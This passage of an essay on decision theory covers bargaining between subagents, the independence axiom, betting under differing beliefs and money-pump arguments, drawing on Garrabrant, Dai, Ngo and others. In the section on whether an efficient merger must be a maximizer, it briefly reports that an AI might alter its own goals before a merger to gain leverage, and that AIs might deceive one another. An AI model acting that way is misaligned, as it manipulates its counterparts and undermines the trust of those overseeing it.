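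Lloyd then adds a rule that weakens such contracts. When the later money arrives, the person should follow the deal the theories would have made if they had known from the start that it was coming, rather than the original deal. The first theory then controls only 55 units. Lloyd's reason is that a person shouldn't be ruled by "the dead hand of her past evidence".

The same rule would cancel a bet on the cake. If Alice and Bob had known that the cake was red, Bob would never have staked his half, so he keeps it. This protects his share as strongly as a stepwise bargain would, but a rule that cancels contracts in the light of later evidence also undermines insurance, since insurance policies and bets both pay out according to what happens. If the first theory foresees that it will get 55 units and not 75, its expected value from the deal is about −33, which is worse than the 0 it would get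 without a deal, so it should refuse to sign.

Lloyd also adjusts the budgets whenever the person's moral views change. A theory that the person has largely given up loses most of its budget, along with its rights under old contracts. Each theory's guaranteed share of the resources therefore equals the person's credence in it at the time of each decision.

### Budgets for worldviews

Philanthropists already divide money in roughly this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently allot it in proportion to credence. The foundation that advises them, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), has described dividing its funds between "worldviews", which may give priority to people alive today, to animals, or to future generations. Lloyd attributes some of the ideas behind the property-rights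 approach to blog posts from 2016 and 2018 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

A worldview usually combines moral views with opinions about the facts, so it is less safe here to assume shared beliefs. Suppose one worldview expects a catastrophe within ten years that would make later grants useless, and another thinks this very unlikely. The first would gladly trade its entire budget after year ten for a little more money now, and the second would accept. This loan is also a bet on the catastrophe, and if the ten years pass without one, the first worldview has no budget left.

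A foundation could allow worldviews to trade favours but not their future budgets. That would stop the largest bets, but also some useful exchanges between worldviews that agree on the facts and have good opportunities at different times. To tell the two kinds of trade apart, the foundation would have to look at why both sides want to trade.

### Bets that no single belief supports

Two councillors might both vote for a new road. One wants more visitors in the town and thinks the road will bring them, while the other wants fewer and thinks the road will take them past it. If either convinced the other about the traffic, they would no longer agree about the road. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for this kind of agreement, in which people's disagreements about the facts and about the goals cancel out.

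In 2014 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter version of the Pareto condition that excludes such cases. Under their *no-betting* condition, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs and there is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it. Nobody has to believe that distribution, and it doesn't have to be correct.

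The bet on the cake passes the first test but fails the second. Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. No single probability lets both gain, so the bet doesn't count as an improvement on the even split. If they refuse it, each gives up 7 by their own beliefs, the same amount as under stepwise bargaining.

The condition still allows trades that don't depend on disagreement. Lloyd's insurance contract passes because both theories accept the 20% chance. The exchange of control over two decisions passes because it involves no uncertainty. Alice and Bob may gamble if they both like gambling enough. If half a cake were worth only 14 to each of them, a bet on the colour would be worth 15 to each at a probability of 50%, so it would pass.

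The no-betting condition also allows the two doctors to follow the test. Their plan is worth 0.8 under any belief about the cause, compared with 0 for giving no drug. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo contrast their result with the usual criticism of speculation in financial markets, that differing beliefs lead people into harmful trades. In their model, agreeing in advance to let the evidence decide can be essential to a good outcome. The no-betting condition fits both cases, because the doctors want the same thing and Alice and Bob don't.

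The condition protects goals but not hypotheses, so it never blocks a change when all the subagents share one utility function. If each subagent prefers a change by its own beliefs, any one subagent's beliefs can serve as the shared belief, because they all value the outcomes identically. The farmer's two subagents, the rainfall records and the seasonal forecast, have the same goal of maximizing the harvest, so the condition doesn't stop the records from losing influence when they predict badly.

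The condition protects a goal only if each party starts with a secure share and keeps it until the group finds an improvement. Compared with no cake, the bet is an improvement for both Alice and Bob at any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so a group that asks only whether the bet beats having no deal will accept it. If Alice and Bob have already made the bet, the condition gives them no reason to cancel it, because both still prefer it to the even split by their own beliefs.

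A stricter test would count against the bet even then. The test, which resembles one that the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed for financial markets, is whether a plan is wasteful under every reasonable belief. If the probability of red is 90%, for example, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A lottery with a 70% chance that Alice gets the whole cake and a 30% chance of an even split would also be worth 27 to her, but 6 to him. At every probability except 0 and 1, some plan that ignores the colour is better for both.

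### Whether refusing the bet overrides the parties

The obvious reply is that Alice and Bob both want the bet. Neither has hidden anything, and each has taken the other's disagreement into account. Refusing the bet would overrule two informed people for the sake of a shared belief that neither holds. It may also be imprudent because, as Critch argued, a party that could have had a better deal is more likely to walk away.

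Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo add that differing beliefs can make compromise easier, because each side expects different consequences from the same agreement. Many political deals, including the two councillors' deal on the road, would fail if the parties first had to find one forecast under which they all gained.

But the agreement between Alice and Bob is weaker evidence of a good plan than agreement usually is, since each accepts the bet only because they think the other is wrong. Even without knowing the colour, an adviser who cares about both can be sure that one of them will lose half a cake, worth 20, so that the other can gain 10. But this calculation compares Alice's utility with Bob's, which is legitimate only if their scales have a common unit. The no-betting condition avoids that assumption.

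The reply is strongest when the subagents are people who share a machine, since refusing the bet then denies two people something they both want. It is weaker within one mind, because no single probability the person could adopt would make the bet good for both sides. Declining it goes against what both subagents want, but not against any judgement about the cake that the person could hold as a whole.

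## Why the bargaining agent does not maximize expected utility

An observer who saw a group strike a single Nash bargain could mistake the group for an expected-utility maximizer. Like the bet on the cake, the bargain maximizes a weighted sum of expected gains. Each subagent's weight is *w*/*x*, its exponent divided by its gain. An expected-utility maximizer with those weights could have made the same choice.

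But *x* is the gain from that particular bargain, so the same subagents will usually end up with different weights if they face different options. An expected-utility maximizer uses the same probabilities and utilities for every choice, so we have to compare several choices to see the difference.

### Two forecasts and two tickets

Suppose a person's two subagents both want as much money as possible and value every dollar equally. The rain subagent thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and the dry subagent thinks there is a 20% chance. They have a dollar to divide between two tickets. The rain ticket returns the money spent on it if it rains, and the dry ticket returns the money spent on it if it doesn't. The subagents have equal weights and get nothing if they can't agree.

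If they spend half on each ticket, each expects 50 cents, and the product of their gains is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Spending everything on the rain ticket would give a product of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and no division gives a product above 0.25. A person with a 50% credence in rain could have bought the same tickets, because at that credence every division is equally good.

Now let the rain ticket pay $2. If the subagents spend a share *a* on it, the rain subagent expects 0.2 + 1.4*a* and the dry subagent expects 0.8 − 0.4*a*. The product is largest when *a* is 13/14, which gives them expected gains of $1.50 and about 43 cents. Dividing their equal exponents by these gains produces weights in the ratio 2 to 7. Since the subagents share a utility function, weighting their expected utilities is equivalent to averaging their probabilities with the same weights, which gives a one-third probability of rain.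 A single person who valued every dollar equally would buy both tickets only at that credence.

| Payout of rain ticket, dry ticket | Share spent on rain ticket | Rain subagent expects | Dry subagent expects | Credence in rain that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/2 |
| $2, $1 | 13/14 | $1.50 | $0.43 | 1/3 |
| $1, $2 | 1/14 | $0.43 | $1.50 | 2/3 |

No sharp credence fits more than one row. The person acts as though rain were less likely when the rain ticket pays more, even though the payout is no evidence about the weather. The higher payout mainly benefits the rain subagent, whose weight falls as its expected gain rises.

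The group is cautious only when its subagents disagree, so its choices can't all be explained as those of a person who is 50% sure of rain and cautious with money. The three choices in the table do fit such a person, who might well keep a fourteenth of the dollar on the worse ticket as insurance. But suppose the tickets are on a fair coin, with heads paying $1.90 and tails $1. Both subagents agree about the coin and want to spend everything on heads, so the group does. A person cautious enough to buy a little of the dry ticket when rain paid $2 would also buy a little of tails.

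Many people make choices with the same pattern. *On The Independence Axiom* describes an urn, made famous by Daniel Ellsberg, that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If they would also rather bet on red than on yellow, no single assignment of probabilities to the colors fits their preferences, because red has a probability of 1/3 and the other two can't both have less. A bargain can produce both preferences. Suppose one subagent thinks 40 of the 60 balls are black and the other thinks 20 are. They give a bet on black a 4/9 and a 2/9 chance of winning, so the product is 8/81. The product for yellow is the same, while the product for red is higher, at 1/3 × 1/3 = 9/81.

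### The couple who might move to California

The ticket example shows that no single credence reproduces the bargain. Garrabrant argues directly against the independence axiom with the example of a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who must decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. They think there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston.

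Garrabrant gives no utilities, so we assume some. Alice values Atlanta at 0.6, and Boston and California at 0.4 each. Bob values Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.4 and California at 1. They have equal weights and a disagreement point of zero.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.3696 |
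| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

If California is ruled out from the start, the couple chooses Boston, which doubles Bob's utility compared with Atlanta and lowers Alice's by a third. With an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback. Bob's expected utility is now so high that switching the fallback to Boston would raise it by only about 5%, while Alice's would fall by about 9%. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates the independence axiom. With these numbers, the reversal happens once the chance of California passes 25%.

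An unweighted sum rates the two cities equally, but the couple are not just breaking a tie differently each time. If Boston were worth only 0.39 to each of them, they would still choose it on its own and still choose Atlanta as the fallback. No fixed weights on their utilities would then allow both choices.

Garrabrant thinks the couple are making no mistake. Bob gets much of what he wants in the possible worlds where he gets the job, so it is fair that Alice's wishes should count for more in the others. If the offer fails, they still move to Atlanta, and they would not pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant applies the same reasoning to a case where they had settled on California without discussing a fallback, and the job then disappeared overnight. They could ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it earlier, and move to Atlanta.

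The argument depends on the couple caring about what might have happened. In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant writes that every argument for utility theory assumes that once people observe something, they stop caring about the worlds where it went differently. A couple that used stepwise bargaining would stop caring in this way, so they would bargain from scratch after the bad news and choose Boston.

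### A merger that needs a coin toss

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about artificial agents. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which involves haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could build a third AI to act for both. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described a case in which the two AIs would refuse to build an expected-utility maximizer.

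One AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to anything else, so an even split is worthless to both. Suppose a paperclip project would succeed with 90% probability and a staple project with 88%. A merged AI that maximized the sum of the two utilities would make paperclips. The AI that wants staples knows this in advance and refuses to merge.

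Both subagents might accept a fair coin toss to decide which project to pursue, since it gives them success chances of 45% and 44%. If the alternative is a war that ruins both, the toss is also the Nash bargain for equal weights, however likely each project is to succeed. But an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both projects, because it values the toss at the average of the two results, which is never more than the better one. It could be indifferent if its weights exactly offset the difference between 90% and 88%, but then any change in either figure would break the tie.

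A reader of Garrabrant's essay proposed that the AIs toss a coin they both trust and then build a maximizer for the winner's goal. That would work, and the AI they built would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The group departs from expected utility earlier, when it prefers the toss to building either AI without one. Another reader asked why the staple maker should hold out for a chance near one half if it would probably lose a war. The answer depends on the disagreement point, and a weaker party would have to accept a coin biased against it.

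Economists have also designed group rules that favour such tosses. The rule in *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) rescales each person's utilities so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then rates each option by its lowest weighted total across a range of allowed weights. If each AI's weight can range from 30% to 70%, the paperclip project scores 0.27, the staple project about 0.26 and the toss about 0.44. As in a Nash bargain, an option's rating gives more weight to whoever does badly under it.

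Dai gave another example, meant to show that different priors alone can prevent a merger. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a combination, but not the same one. Each expects 2.7 from trying its own combination if they stay separate. A merged AI that averaged their priors would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe alone. Dai concludes that the AIs would refuse to merge.

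The refusal depends on a difference in goals as well as priors, because each AI must care only about its own dollar. If they had the same goals, including a good use for both dollars, two tries would be worth at most 3 to either of them and leaving the safe alone would be worth 4, so they would want to merge.

### Putting the lost offer into the outcome

Defenders of the independence axiom have standard replies to cases like these. In a similar case, a parent with one car to give and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the car to either child outright. *On The Independence Axiom* reports two responses from earlier essays. Benja Fallenstein argued that if the parent cares how the decision was made, the outcome should include that, so that "the car after a fair toss" and "the car by decree" are different outcomes. Academian suggested that such preferences are too weak to matter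 when more is at stake. This second response doesn't help with Dai's AIs, because their coin toss raises the staple maker's chance of success from zero to 44%.

One of Garrabrant's readers applied Fallenstein's approach to the couple and argued that their joint utility function should depend on whether Bob got the offer. Atlanta after a failed application is then a different outcome from Atlanta when there was never a job, so the couple can value the two differently without breaking the axiom. The reader considered this a far more natural way to combine two people.

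The proposal works for a single choice, for the same reason that every single Nash bargain maximizes some weighted sum. But the couple's choice of fallback depends on the chance of an offer. They would have chosen Boston if the chance had been 10%, and they choose Atlanta at 80%. Bob applied and got no offer in both cases, so the cases differ only in the odds he once had. To fit both choices, the outcome must include those odds, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about them for their own sake.

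The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends redescribing outcomes in general. He holds that a utility function covers everything an agent ultimately cares about, so any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, and "this is as it should be." *On The Independence Axiom* objects that a condition nobody could violate gives no guidance. Among the academic critics Schwarz lists, Lara Buchak rejects what she calls global redescriptions, which build features of a whole gamble into each of its outcomes, and Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin reject redescriptions of every kind.

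Schwarz and the essay largely agree about the facts but disagree about what the theory is for. If outcomes can include past odds, the bargaining couple maximize expected utility, but then so does everyone, and we can't use that description to predict what an agent will do. The claim that a bargaining agent doesn't maximize expected utility therefore applies to outcomes described in terms of things its subagents care about, such as cities, dollars or paperclips.

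### Whether a couple can have preferences

In the discussion of the essay, Garrabrant asked whether someone who denies that the couple can have preferences would also deny that Bob can. Closed Limelike Curves, a pseudonymous commenter, answered that it depends on how we define preferences, but that group rankings don't behave like them. The commenter added that groups may have good reasons to use rules that would be irrational in a person, for instance because members might lie or lack information. But the commenter argued that we should call these rules mechanisms or institutions, or people will think that Nash bargaining is a rival theory of rationality and use it to dismiss the standard one.

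That answer leaves Garrabrant's question about Bob open. The question matters for subagents because the theory also models Bob as a group. If a group can't have preferences, it's unclear why a person with conflicting aims can.

The couple's ranking also has more of the usual features of a preference than the objection suggests. Ranking plans by the product of expected gains orders all plans consistently. The weights *w*/*x* change from one bargain to the next, but the ranking doesn't, as long as the disagreement point stays fixed. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont 2018) studies a rule of this kind for people with different beliefs, measuring each person's utility from their own worst outcome. Adding an outcome that everyone finds at least as good as their original worst one never changes how the rule ranks the others. Sprumont proved that only rules of this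 form combine that property with continuity and respect for unanimous strict preferences.

Rules that also rescale by each person's best outcome, like the one Kurata and Nakamura propose, lack this property. In Sprumont's example, two patients have different diseases, and each disease may have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one. A rule that adds rescaled utilities ranks a good treatment for the first disease alone equally with a good treatment for the second alone. If researchers learn that an excellent treatment for the second disease is impossible, a good one becomes that patient's best outcome, and the rule then ranks it above a good treatment for the first. The product ranks the two policies equally in both cases, but in this example that is only because each policy leaves one patient with nothing and so scores zero.

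Another comment proposed insurance, with the couple living in Boston if the job fell through and Bob compensating Alice. This might leave both better off than living in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that if one partner can transfer utility to the other at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and settle up afterwards. The example assumes that no payment could make up for living in the wrong city. The couple's case against the independence axiom is therefore weaker when the stakes are money than when they are things people can't easily trade.

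### Why Harsanyi's theorem does not settle it

Closed Limelike Curves also argued that Harsanyi settled the matter in the 1950s by proving that a weighted sum is the only rational way to combine people's preferences. But that version of the theorem assumes that the group maximizes expected utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists the premises. Expected utility theory, including the independence axiom, must hold for the overall evaluation as well as for each individual's, and a prospect that is at least as good for everyone must be at least as good overall. Garrabrant's couple reject the independence axiom for the group, so a theorem that assumes the axiom can't refute their position.

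The version of the theorem that describes Pareto-optimal plans doesn't assume it, but also proves less. *Total utilitarianism is fine* points out that even if a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, it doesn't follow that a group must use one. The essay adds that a product of utilities can pick out any point on a straight stretch of the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other plan improves on for everyone. A weighted sum either ranks one end of the stretch highest or ranks all its points equally. The possible tosses between paperclips and staples form such a stretch.

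Harsanyi's theorem is even less help when the members have different beliefs. Sprumont cites a 1995 result by Mongin, as do Kurata and Nakamura, that resembles the impossibility results of 1979 and 1989. If a group with different beliefs maximizes expected utility, with utilities that don't depend on the facts, it can usually respect every unanimous preference only by copying one member. Sprumont describes two alternatives. The group can keep maximizing expected utility and overrule some unanimous preferences, as it does when it refuses spurious unanimity, or it can respect unanimity and give up maximizing expected utility.

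Nash bargaining belongs with the second approach. Sprumont also suggests that a group can be more rational when its members agree than when they don't. The tickets illustrate this, since the bargaining agent bets on the coin exactly as an expected utility maximizer would and differs only in how it bets on the weather.

### Whether an efficient merger must be a maximizer

A more serious challenge came up in the discussion of Ngo's *Coalitional agency*. Ngo had argued that merging into an expected-utility maximizer is too inflexible. If Alice and Bob value every slice of cake equally, a maximizer of their weighted utilities gives everything to Alice, gives everything to Bob, or is indifferent to who gets it. In the last case, the slightest incentive could make it favor either of them.

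One reader replied that people who valued every slice equally would like the indifferent maximizer. It would give all the cake to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply. If that were equally likely to be Alice or Bob, each would have an even chance of getting slightly more than twice what they could have had alone, which is a little more on average. Another reader argued more generally that two AIs that merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, because otherwise a different merger would be better for both. The mergers that reach the frontier are exactly those that produce an expected-utility maximizer, with a coin toss first to choose which one if the frontier is straight at that point. On this view, bargaining only determines the weights.

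The argument is right for a merger that covers every future choice. The couple's plan to take California if possible and otherwise Atlanta maximizes a weighted sum in which Alice's utility counts about 1.9 times as much as Bob's. If they built a machine to decide using those weights and the offer failed, it would send them to Atlanta without taking California into account, because Atlanta scores higher with those weights. An observer could not tell from the machine's choices that a bargain lay behind them.

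Bargaining separately over each choice can also lose money. Suppose the subagents with the weather forecasts get both of the unequal offers for the same day, with a dollar to spend on each, and settle them one at a time. For each offer, they spend 13/14 of a dollar on the double-paying ticket and 1/14 on the other. Rain or shine, they collect 27/14 dollars, about $1.93. If they bargained over both offers together, they would buy only the double-paying tickets and collect $2 whatever the weather, about 7 cents more, which both subagents would prefer.

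Ngo didn't dispute that consistency is efficient, but replied that parties often can't build a consistent agent without giving one of them too much power. If each spouse decides some matters alone, their choices will sometimes clash, and the outcome won't be on the Pareto frontier. One spouse could instead decide everything and take the other's wishes into account, but once in power, that spouse would have little reason to keep considering those wishes. Ngo compared this to countries that put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone to rule without it.

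A reader, crediting Tim Freeman, suggested that two AIs could get around the problem by jointly supervising the construction of their successor, checking its code, and then handing over their resources and shutting down. Ngo replied that this works if the code contains an explicit utility function to merge, but not if each AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret. An AI might also change its own goals before the merger to strengthen its position, for example by making itself furious at getting less cake. The reader suggested consulting records of how each AI was trained. Ngo doubted this would help much, because an AI clever enough to uncover deception may face one just as clever at deceiving.

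Ngo's other objection is that Alice and Bob can't list every future choice when they merge. For example, suppose the subagents choosing weather tickets expect only tickets that pay $1 each, and merge into a maximizer with a 50% credence in rain. Then someone offers a rain ticket that pays $1.01. The maximizer spends the whole dollar on it, and the dry subagent's expectation falls from 50 cents to about 20. A new Nash bargain would have moved less than half a cent to the rain ticket.

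If the subagents had foreseen such bonuses and thought them equally likely on either ticket, the dry subagent would have had no reason to object to the maximizer. The maximizer would back whichever ticket had the bonus, and each subagent would expect 50.5 cents on average, compared with 50.3 from bargaining each time. The dry subagent should therefore accept the maximizer if it expects the surprises to favour each side about equally, and refuse if it has no idea what they will be and could not tolerate surprises that favour the other side.

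## Whether a bargaining agent can be exploited

A common argument for maximizing expected utility is that a trader could turn any other kind of agent into a *money pump*. The agent would accept a series of deals that together lose it money whatever happens. An agent whose subagents bargain doesn't always maximize expected utility, so the argument may apply to it. How vulnerable it is depends on what counts as a loss.

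### Three kinds of loss

A *sure loss* leaves the group with less than it started with, whatever happens. A *missed sure gain* leaves it with less than another available plan would have, whatever happens, though it may still have more than at the start. A *jointly rejected plan* is one that every subagent, by its own beliefs, would have swapped at the start for another available plan.

A group that suffers a sure loss has also missed a sure gain, if it could have declined all the trades. A group that misses a sure gain has followed a jointly rejected plan, if it could have shared out that gain among its members. But a group can follow a jointly rejected plan without missing a sure gain. For example, when Alice and Bob bargain after the robot has seen the cake, they split it, and each expects 20. Both would rather have bet the whole cake on its colour, for an expected 27. But splitting wastes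 no cake, and whatever the colour, one of them gets more from the split than from the bet, so they have not missed a sure gain.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) draws a similar distinction for single agents. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose.

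### An outsider between Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of the unopened cake and have agreed not to bet with each other. Half a cake is worth 20 to its owner and the second half adds 10, with any part of the second half adding a proportional share of that 10.

An outsider offers a bet to Alice, who is 90% sure that the cake is red. If it is green, she gives up her half, and if it is red, she receives some extra cake. Her half is worth 20 to her if the cake is green, so her expected loss is 2 (10% of 20). An extra ninth of a cake would be worth about 2.2 to her if the cake is red, so her expected gain from it is also 2 (90% of 2.2). She therefore accepts the bet if it offers her more than a ninth of a cake. The outsider then offers Bob the same bet with the colours swapped.

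If the cake is red, the outsider takes Bob's half, gives Alice a little over a ninth of the cake, and keeps almost 7/18. If the cake is green, the outsider takes Alice's half, gives Bob the same share, and keeps the same amount. Either way, Alice and Bob together lose more than a third of their cake, although each expected to come out slightly ahead.

The outsider can do this only because Alice and Bob have not made a bet that they could have made with each other. They could have shared whatever an outsider can take for certain. Once they have staked the whole cake on its colour, Alice would want at least 4.5 times as much green cake for any red cake she gave up, and Bob would want the reverse, so no outsider could offer trades that both would accept and still make a profit. The outsider also fails if Alice and Bob are only 60% confident, because Alice would then ask for two thirds of a cake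 and Bob has only half a cake to give up.

Feinberg and Scarsini (2003), in *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, calculate the outsider's profit for people who value every dollar equally. They add up the highest probability that anyone in the group gives each possible outcome, then subtract 1. The result is the sure profit on each dollar the outsider promises to pay out. For Alice and Bob it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 80 cents. The outsider charges each of them 90 cents for a ticket, which pays Alice a dollar if the cake is red and Bob a dollar if it is green, so the outsider has to pay out only one dollar. The profit is zero only when everyone has the same beliefs.

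People who are each perfectly consistent can therefore lose money as a group. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) treat the absence of sure profits for outsiders as the basic test of economic rationality, and apply it to markets as well as individuals. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) had already applied a similar test to the players of a game. They argued that it supports a weakened form of the common prior that economists usually just assume.

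### What it takes to refuse the outsider

Requiring Alice and Bob to approve every outside deal jointly isn't enough to prevent exploitation if they judge the deals one at a time. Alice's deal slightly raises her expected utility and leaves Bob's unchanged, so he has no reason to veto it. It also raises the product of their expected gains, so they would approve it even if they ranked deals by Nash's rule. The same is true of Bob's deal a day later.

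They need to consider both deals together or apply a stricter test to each. Together, the deals fail the no-betting condition, because Alice gains only if the probability of red is above 90% and Bob only if it is below 10%. For a stricter test, the group could use a single probability for all dealings with outsiders and keep its members' separate beliefs for dividing things among themselves. At 50%, Alice's deal carries an even chance of losing half a cake and an even chance of gaining a ninth of a cake, so the group turns it down.

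Feinberg and Scarsini recommend that the members go further and replace their beliefs with a joint one. They choose the joint belief that minimizes the outsider's best expected profit per dollar promised. To calculate it, they take the highest probability that anyone gives each outcome and scale these down until they add up to 1, so Alice and Bob would settle on 50%. Feinberg and Scarsini don't claim that this belief is right, and they acknowledge an odd consequence. Suppose one person gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The first outcome's joint probability is only 38%, although both people put it at 50%.

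Using a single probability for outside deals is the less drastic remedy for a group that wants its members to keep their separate opinions. Alice and Bob then keep their whole cake and their separate beliefs. They still forgo the 7 that each expected to gain by betting, but protecting their shares already required that.

### Separate bargains over the weather tickets

The subagents with the two weather forecasts lose money even though they make every decision jointly. They bargained over each of the two unequal offers separately and put a fourteenth of each dollar on the worse ticket, so they collected $1.93 instead of $2, whatever the weather. They missed a sure gain, but nobody took anything from them, since they spent $2 and could have got all of it back.

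But a ticket seller can use the same habit to cause them a sure loss relative to what they hold. Suppose they already own a dollar's worth of each double-paying ticket, which guarantees them $2. The seller offers to swap a fourteenth of the rain ticket for a fourteenth of an ordinary dry ticket. If they consider the rain ticket on its own and measure their gains from having nothing, the swap raises the product of those gains from 1.60 × 0.40 = 0.64 to about 0.643, so they accept and would even pay a fraction of a cent to do so. They then accept the opposite swap for the dry ticket, which leaves them with a guaranteed $1.93.

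One bargain over everything they own would prevent the sure loss. Each subagent expects $2 from the two tickets together. The first swap would raise the dry subagent's expectation to about $2.03 but lower the rain subagent's to $1.90, so the product would fall from 4 to about 3.85 and they would refuse. They could also change the disagreement point, since the loss comes from measuring gains from zero when they already hold tickets they value. If each keeps its current tickets unless both agree to a change, the rain subagent vetoes the first swap, which would lower its expectation from $1.60 to $1.50, and the dry subagent vetoes the other.

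A veto doesn't solve the original two-offer problem, because the subagents start with money and no tickets. They have to notice that the two offers should be considered together, which is easy when both come on the same day but hard when the choices are years apart.

### How the couple could pay twice

The couple who may move to California can lose by changing their minds. Before they hear about Bob's job, they want Atlanta as the fallback, but they would choose Boston if they bargained from scratch after bad news.

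Suppose their original plan has Boston as the fallback. An adviser offers to change it to Atlanta for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.01. They accept, because even after the fee the product of their expected utilities rises from 0.352 to about 0.357. If Bob gets no offer, the adviser proposes moving to Boston after all, for a further fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.05. When they bargain again, they accept this too. They therefore take a sure loss, because they end up in the same city as under the original plan but have paid one fee if Bob gets the job and two if he doesn't.

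The couple can avoid being exploited by looking ahead. If they know they will bargain again after bad news, they know an Atlanta fallback will not last, so they don't pay for it. They keep Boston as the fallback and lose nothing to the adviser. However, Alice now expects 0.40 instead of the 0.44 she would have had under the plan they both thought fairer, because that plan's promise to compensate her for Bob's good prospects was never credible.

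### When looking ahead is not enough

Foresight can't help a group that has no earlier choice to change. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices Alice and Bob will face. After heads, they can take 10 each, or give Alice 16 and Bob 6. After tails, they can take 10each, or give Alice 6 and Bob 16. They have equal weights, and both get nothing if they disagree.

A bargain struck after the toss gives them 10 each, because 10 × 10 = 100 is more than 16 × 6 = 96. Each therefore expects 10 before the toss. If they had committed to the unequal option in both cases, each would have expected 11. If they can also draw lots after the toss, each expects about 10.4, still less than 11. So both reject in advance the plan they know they will carry out. Differing beliefs don't cause this, because they agree that the coin is fair.

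The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an example with this structure against *ex-ante prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people whose expected well-being is lower. On this view, we should apply a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then add up the results. The Nash bargain with equal weights does the same with each subagent's expected gain, using the logarithm, so Gustafsson's argument applies to it directly.

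Gustafsson shows that, over a sequence of choices, ex-ante prioritarianism can require a plan that gives everyone a lower expectation than another plan they could have followed. Its defenders often point out that it never chooses an option if everyone expects more from another, but this holds only for single choices. Stepwise bargaining has the same defect. This objection is more serious than the objection that Alice and Bob miss gains by not betting on the cake, because an outsider couldn't answer it by saying that one of them is mistaken about the odds.

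### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant responds to the money pump by arguing that the couple should keep to the plan and refuse to pay to switch to Boston. Decision theorists call such an agent *resolute*. Writers on AI often call it *updateless*, meaning that it keeps following the plan that looked best at the outset, whatever it has since learned.

The reply works because a group that bargains once over a whole plan and never reopens the bargain acts like an expected-utility maximizer with fixed starting weights, so nobody can lead it into any of the three losses. Alice and Bob would take the unequal option after either toss, and each would expect 11. But this kind of bargain also includes bets. If Bob thought the cake was green and it turns out to be red, being resolute means he has to let Alice eat all of it.

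Resolution is also hard for people. Garrabrant lets Alice and Bob ask later what they would have agreed to, so they don't need to foresee every case. But to answer, they have to remember the odds they once faced and agree on what they would have decided given those odds. By then they know who gains from each answer. If they dispute whether Bob's chance of an offer was 80% or 20%, they are also disputing where to live, because the fallback would have been Atlanta at 80% and Boston at 20%.

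One reader of Garrabrant's essay suggested that a promise changes the options. Bob would still be happier in Boston, but choosing it would now mean upsetting Alice. That may be enough to make a married couple keep their agreements. It is less clear what would play the same role between two hypotheses in one mind.

A plan also needs a starting date, and Gustafsson argues that any choice of date is arbitrary. If each person follows the plan that looked best when they first had to choose, two people who start at different times can still produce an outcome that both would have rejected. Suppose Alice's first choice comes only after heads and Bob's only after tails. Each already knows how the coin landed, so each picks 10 for both of them. Starting the plan at the beginning of time creates another problem, because people who might never have existed have no clear expectations at that point. Subagents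 face a similar problem, since a worldview that a person first came across at thirty was not represented in a bargain made at twenty.

Gustafsson also objects that resolution gives up the idea behind prioritarianism, which is that the worse off have priority. After heads, the plan gives Alice 16 and Bob 6 when both could have had 10, and everyone involved knows it. This objection has less force against bargaining, which rests on agreement. Bob accepted the risk because he might have got the 16. But anyone who chose bargaining to guarantee each subagent something at every decision has lost that guarantee.

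### How long an old plan should bind

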